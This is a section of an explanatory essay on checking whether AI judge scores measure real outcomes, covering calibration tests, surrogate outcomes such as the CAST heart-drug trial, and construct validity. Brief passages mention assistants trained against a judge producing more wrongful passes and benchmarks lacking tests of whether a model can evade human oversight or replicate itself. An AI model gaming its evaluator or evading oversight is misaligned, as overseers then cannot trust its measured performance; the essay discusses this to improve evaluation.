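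A random sample can also stop being random when some people don't answer. Suppose 50 per cent of customers whose problem was solved answer the follow-up call, compared with 80 per cent of those whose problem was not. System A's success rate among those who answer would be 48 per cent. The company should compare the judge's pass rate for customers who answered with its rate for those who did not, although similar rates would not rule out this bias.

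Landesberg and Narayan tested how an unrepresentative labelled sample affects estimates, using answer pairs from Chatbot Arena. One answer was truly preferred in about 51 per cent of the pairs. Their method's estimate was 14 points too low when the labelled sample put that share at 30 per cent, and 14 points too high when the sample put it at 70 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within about one point of the true share, as Lee and colleagues had predicted for a judge with unchanged error rates. But with a representative sample, Landesberg and Narayan's method had a smaller typical error, 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

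### Testing whether a calibration carries over

A calibration converts an evaluator's scores into expected outcomes. It can stop working when the evaluator changes, as in the essay audit, where replacing one model with its successor moved the average mark by 133 points. It can also stop working when the same evaluator scores a different system.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a test for this. They collected answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts from five systems based on Llama models. GPT-4.1 nano served as the cheap judge, and scores from GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, served as the reference. The procedure is:

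1. Use labelled answers from the first system to fit a curve that predicts the reference score from the judge's score and, optionally, the answer's length.
2. Apply the curve to another system's answers.
3. Obtain reference scores for a random sample of that system's answers.
4. Subtract the predicted scores from the reference scores and average the differences, which statisticians call residuals.

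The average residual estimates the error in the second system's calibrated average. If it is clearly different from zero, Landesberg and Narayan advise either fitting a new curve or not reporting an absolute score for that system.

Three systems passed the check: a copy of the first system with a different random seed, the same model with another prompt, and a larger Llama model. The fourth, which was told to give poor, confusing answers, failed with an average residual of −0.31. Landesberg and Narayan say the ranking was still right because the fourth system's corrected score, about 0.48, was well below the others' 0.75. But if 0.48 is the corrected score, the uncorrected score was about 0.79, which put the bad system above the others. So either 0.48 is the uncorrected score or the ranking was wrong.

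The reference in this experiment was another language model, so the test detected a changed relationship between two automatic evaluators. It doesn't show how well either measured what people wanted. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to programming problems, and unit tests supplied the reference. The average residual was −0.065, which was also too large to be due to chance.

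Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labelled outputs per system, which may be too few to detect errors large enough to change a decision. Suppose the company calibrates its judge on System A and applies the result to the confident System B. The calibrated estimate would be about 64 per cent, nine points above System B's true rate of 55. The usual 5 per cent test would detect this error about 28 per cent of the time with 50 outcomes from System B, half the time with 100, and about 79 per cent of the time with 200. The company should therefore report an interval for the average residual rather than just a pass.

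Errors can also cancel out and leave an average of zero, as Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge. The judge might be ten points too generous on hardware faults and ten too harsh on passwords. They suggest repeating the test within subgroups or within tenths of the score range, which takes more labels.

Scores put to a new use need a new check, even if the judge and the systems stay the same. In Landesberg's best-of-four experiment, the judge with an overall correlation of 0.47 picked the best answer only 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. New outcomes are also needed after an assistant is trained against the judge, because outcomes from the earlier version would miss the wrongful passes that training had made more common.

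### When the recorded outcome is a substitute

The company records what customers say a week after the reply. Some problems will return in the second week, and some customers will say their problem is solved just to end the call. If a tenth of the problems solved at one week come back within a month, System A's one-month success rate is 54 per cent, but a perfect sample of one-week reports would still give 60 per cent.

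Even random mistakes in the records can distort a check on yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose one customer in ten gives the wrong answer, regardless of the judge's verdict. System A's recorded success rate would fall from 60 to 58 per cent, and the judge's apparent agreement with outcomes would fall from 82 to 76 per cent.

If people make the same mistakes as the judge, the judge will look more accurate than it is. For example, if the company asked reviewers to read the exchanges instead of calling customers, a confident tone could mislead both the reviewers and the judge. Their agreement would then count as evidence of the judge's accuracy on replies where both were wrong.

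Reviewers may also disagree with each other. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' replies about mental health. Their intraclass correlations, which measure reliability, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so the highest correlation even a perfect judge's scores could have with one psychiatrist's ratings would be between 0.29 and 0.54.

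Averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would help if their disagreements were random errors. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would then take about ten raters at the upper figure and 42 at the lower one. But if the psychiatrists disagreed about what makes a reply safe, the average would describe the balance of opinion in that group. Caban takes such low agreement as a sign that the construct needs a better definition, and advises against accepting a lower standard.

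Slow outcomes create another difficulty. If the company wants to know whether customers renew their contracts a year later, it may have replaced System A before the results arrive, so it will probably use an earlier sign instead, such as how many customers reopen their tickets within a week. Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

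In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent premature heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs prevented these deaths. Patients first took a drug, and those whose irregular beats it suppressed then received either that drug or a placebo at random.

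Echt and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

The drugs suppressed premature heartbeats, as the heart recordings showed. More recordings, including ones from new patients, would have confirmed this, but doctors had to count deaths to discover the harm. The earlier link between premature beats and death was also real, but it came from comparing patients who had different numbers of premature beats. It did not show what would happen when a drug changed that number.

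Landesberg and Narayan discuss this problem as the "surrogate paradox", in which a change can improve a surrogate that is correlated with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. The strict condition for a safe surrogate, which they attribute to the statistician Ross Prentice, is that the treatment gives no further information about the outcome once we know the surrogate. The heart drugs did not meet that condition because they affected survival in ways other than suppressing premature beats.

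The company could make the same mistake with reopened tickets. Under System A, customers who don't reopen a ticket may usually have had their problem solved. But if a new assistant made tickets harder to reopen, fewer would be reopened even if the assistant solved fewer problems. To find out whether customers who didn't reopen a ticket had still usually had their problem solved, the company would have to observe the slower outcome for at least some of the new assistant's customers.

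### Scores that are the specification

Some scores need no outside check because they define success. If a contract requires a program to pass 50 named tests, a program that passes them has met that term. In a programming contest, the winner is whoever scores highest under the contest's rules. In these cases, fresh samples can show how often a system meets the specification.

The objection fails when people use the score to support a broader claim. Caban gives the example of a rule that marks an answer correct if it contains the word "Paris". A system could answer that the capital of France is Madrid, not Paris, and the rule would pass it every time. The rule perfectly measures whether an answer contains "Paris", but if the developer would want to change it after seeing that reply, containing the word was never the real specification.

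Benchmarks in use have similar faults. An audit by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Caban, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. If the score defined success, that agent would count as handling more than a third of airline requests. The comparison with maintainers' decisions likewise showed that passing SWE-bench's tests is not the same as writing an acceptable patch.

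### Qualities with no single outcome

A different objection is that no held-out outcome exists for a construct such as helpfulness. People can disagree about whether a reply was helpful even after they know everything that followed. A developer can still test what the claim of helpfulness implies. Caban lists several kinds of evidence, which the support company might apply as follows:

| Kind of evidence | What the company would check | A result that would count against the score |
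|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the scored conversations cover the help that customers seek | The sample contains no billing disputes |
| Criterion | Whether higher scores go with more solved problems | Scores have no relation to solved problems |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other measures of helpfulness | Experienced agents rank the replies quite differently |
| Discriminant | Whether scores are unrelated to things that should not matter | Scores mostly follow the length of the reply |

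None of these results would establish on its own that the score measures helpfulness, but together they can support or weaken the claim. Suppose the score correlates at 0.30 with solved problems, which looks like modest support. If the score also correlates at 0.70 with reply length, and length correlates at 0.40 with solved problems, the partial correlation between score and solved problems, controlling for length, is only about 0.03. Length alone would predict solved problems better than the score does. Each of these checks also needs a random sample that nobody has used for tuning.

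Benchmarks can have large gaps in content. Caban cites a study that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed in the European Union's AI rules. Nearly 62 per cent of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight or replicate itself. Even if judges agreed closely on the existing questions, we would learn nothing about those capabilities.

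For tests of AI agents, Caban proposes an upper limit on validity:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃.

*V*₁ measures how closely the test's tasks match the intended range of tasks. *V*₂ measures how well results with simulated users agree with results from real users. *V*₃ measures how well the grader agrees with an independent human reference. If the values were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit would be their product, 0.42, even though none of the three looks especially poor.

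Caban presents the limit as an unproven conceptual model. It assumes the three weaknesses are independent and multiplies quantities of different kinds, such as a distance between distributions and a coefficient of agreement. He gives no separate way to measure total validity, so nobody can test the inequality. Errors can cancel as well as accumulate. For example, the company's judge gives exactly the right average for an assistant that solves 75 per cent of problems, although its verdicts on individual replies are often wrong.

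Caban also could not calculate the limit for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. They came from four benchmarks, three of which are graded by fixed rules. Grading by a fixed rule involves no second rater, so *V*₃ is undefined. The fourth uses a language model for part of its grading, but Caban found no published comparison of that model's grades with people's. Even some of his figures for *V*₁ come from errors that the original audit classed as grading faults.

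The three components are still useful when considered separately. A company testing an agent with simulated customers could have experts review the tasks, run some of the same tasks with real customers, and compare the grader's verdicts with known outcomes. Caban suggests 100 tasks for the expert review and at least 50 for the comparison with real users. Reporting the three results separately would show which part of the test to improve, without relying on the unproved step of multiplying them together.
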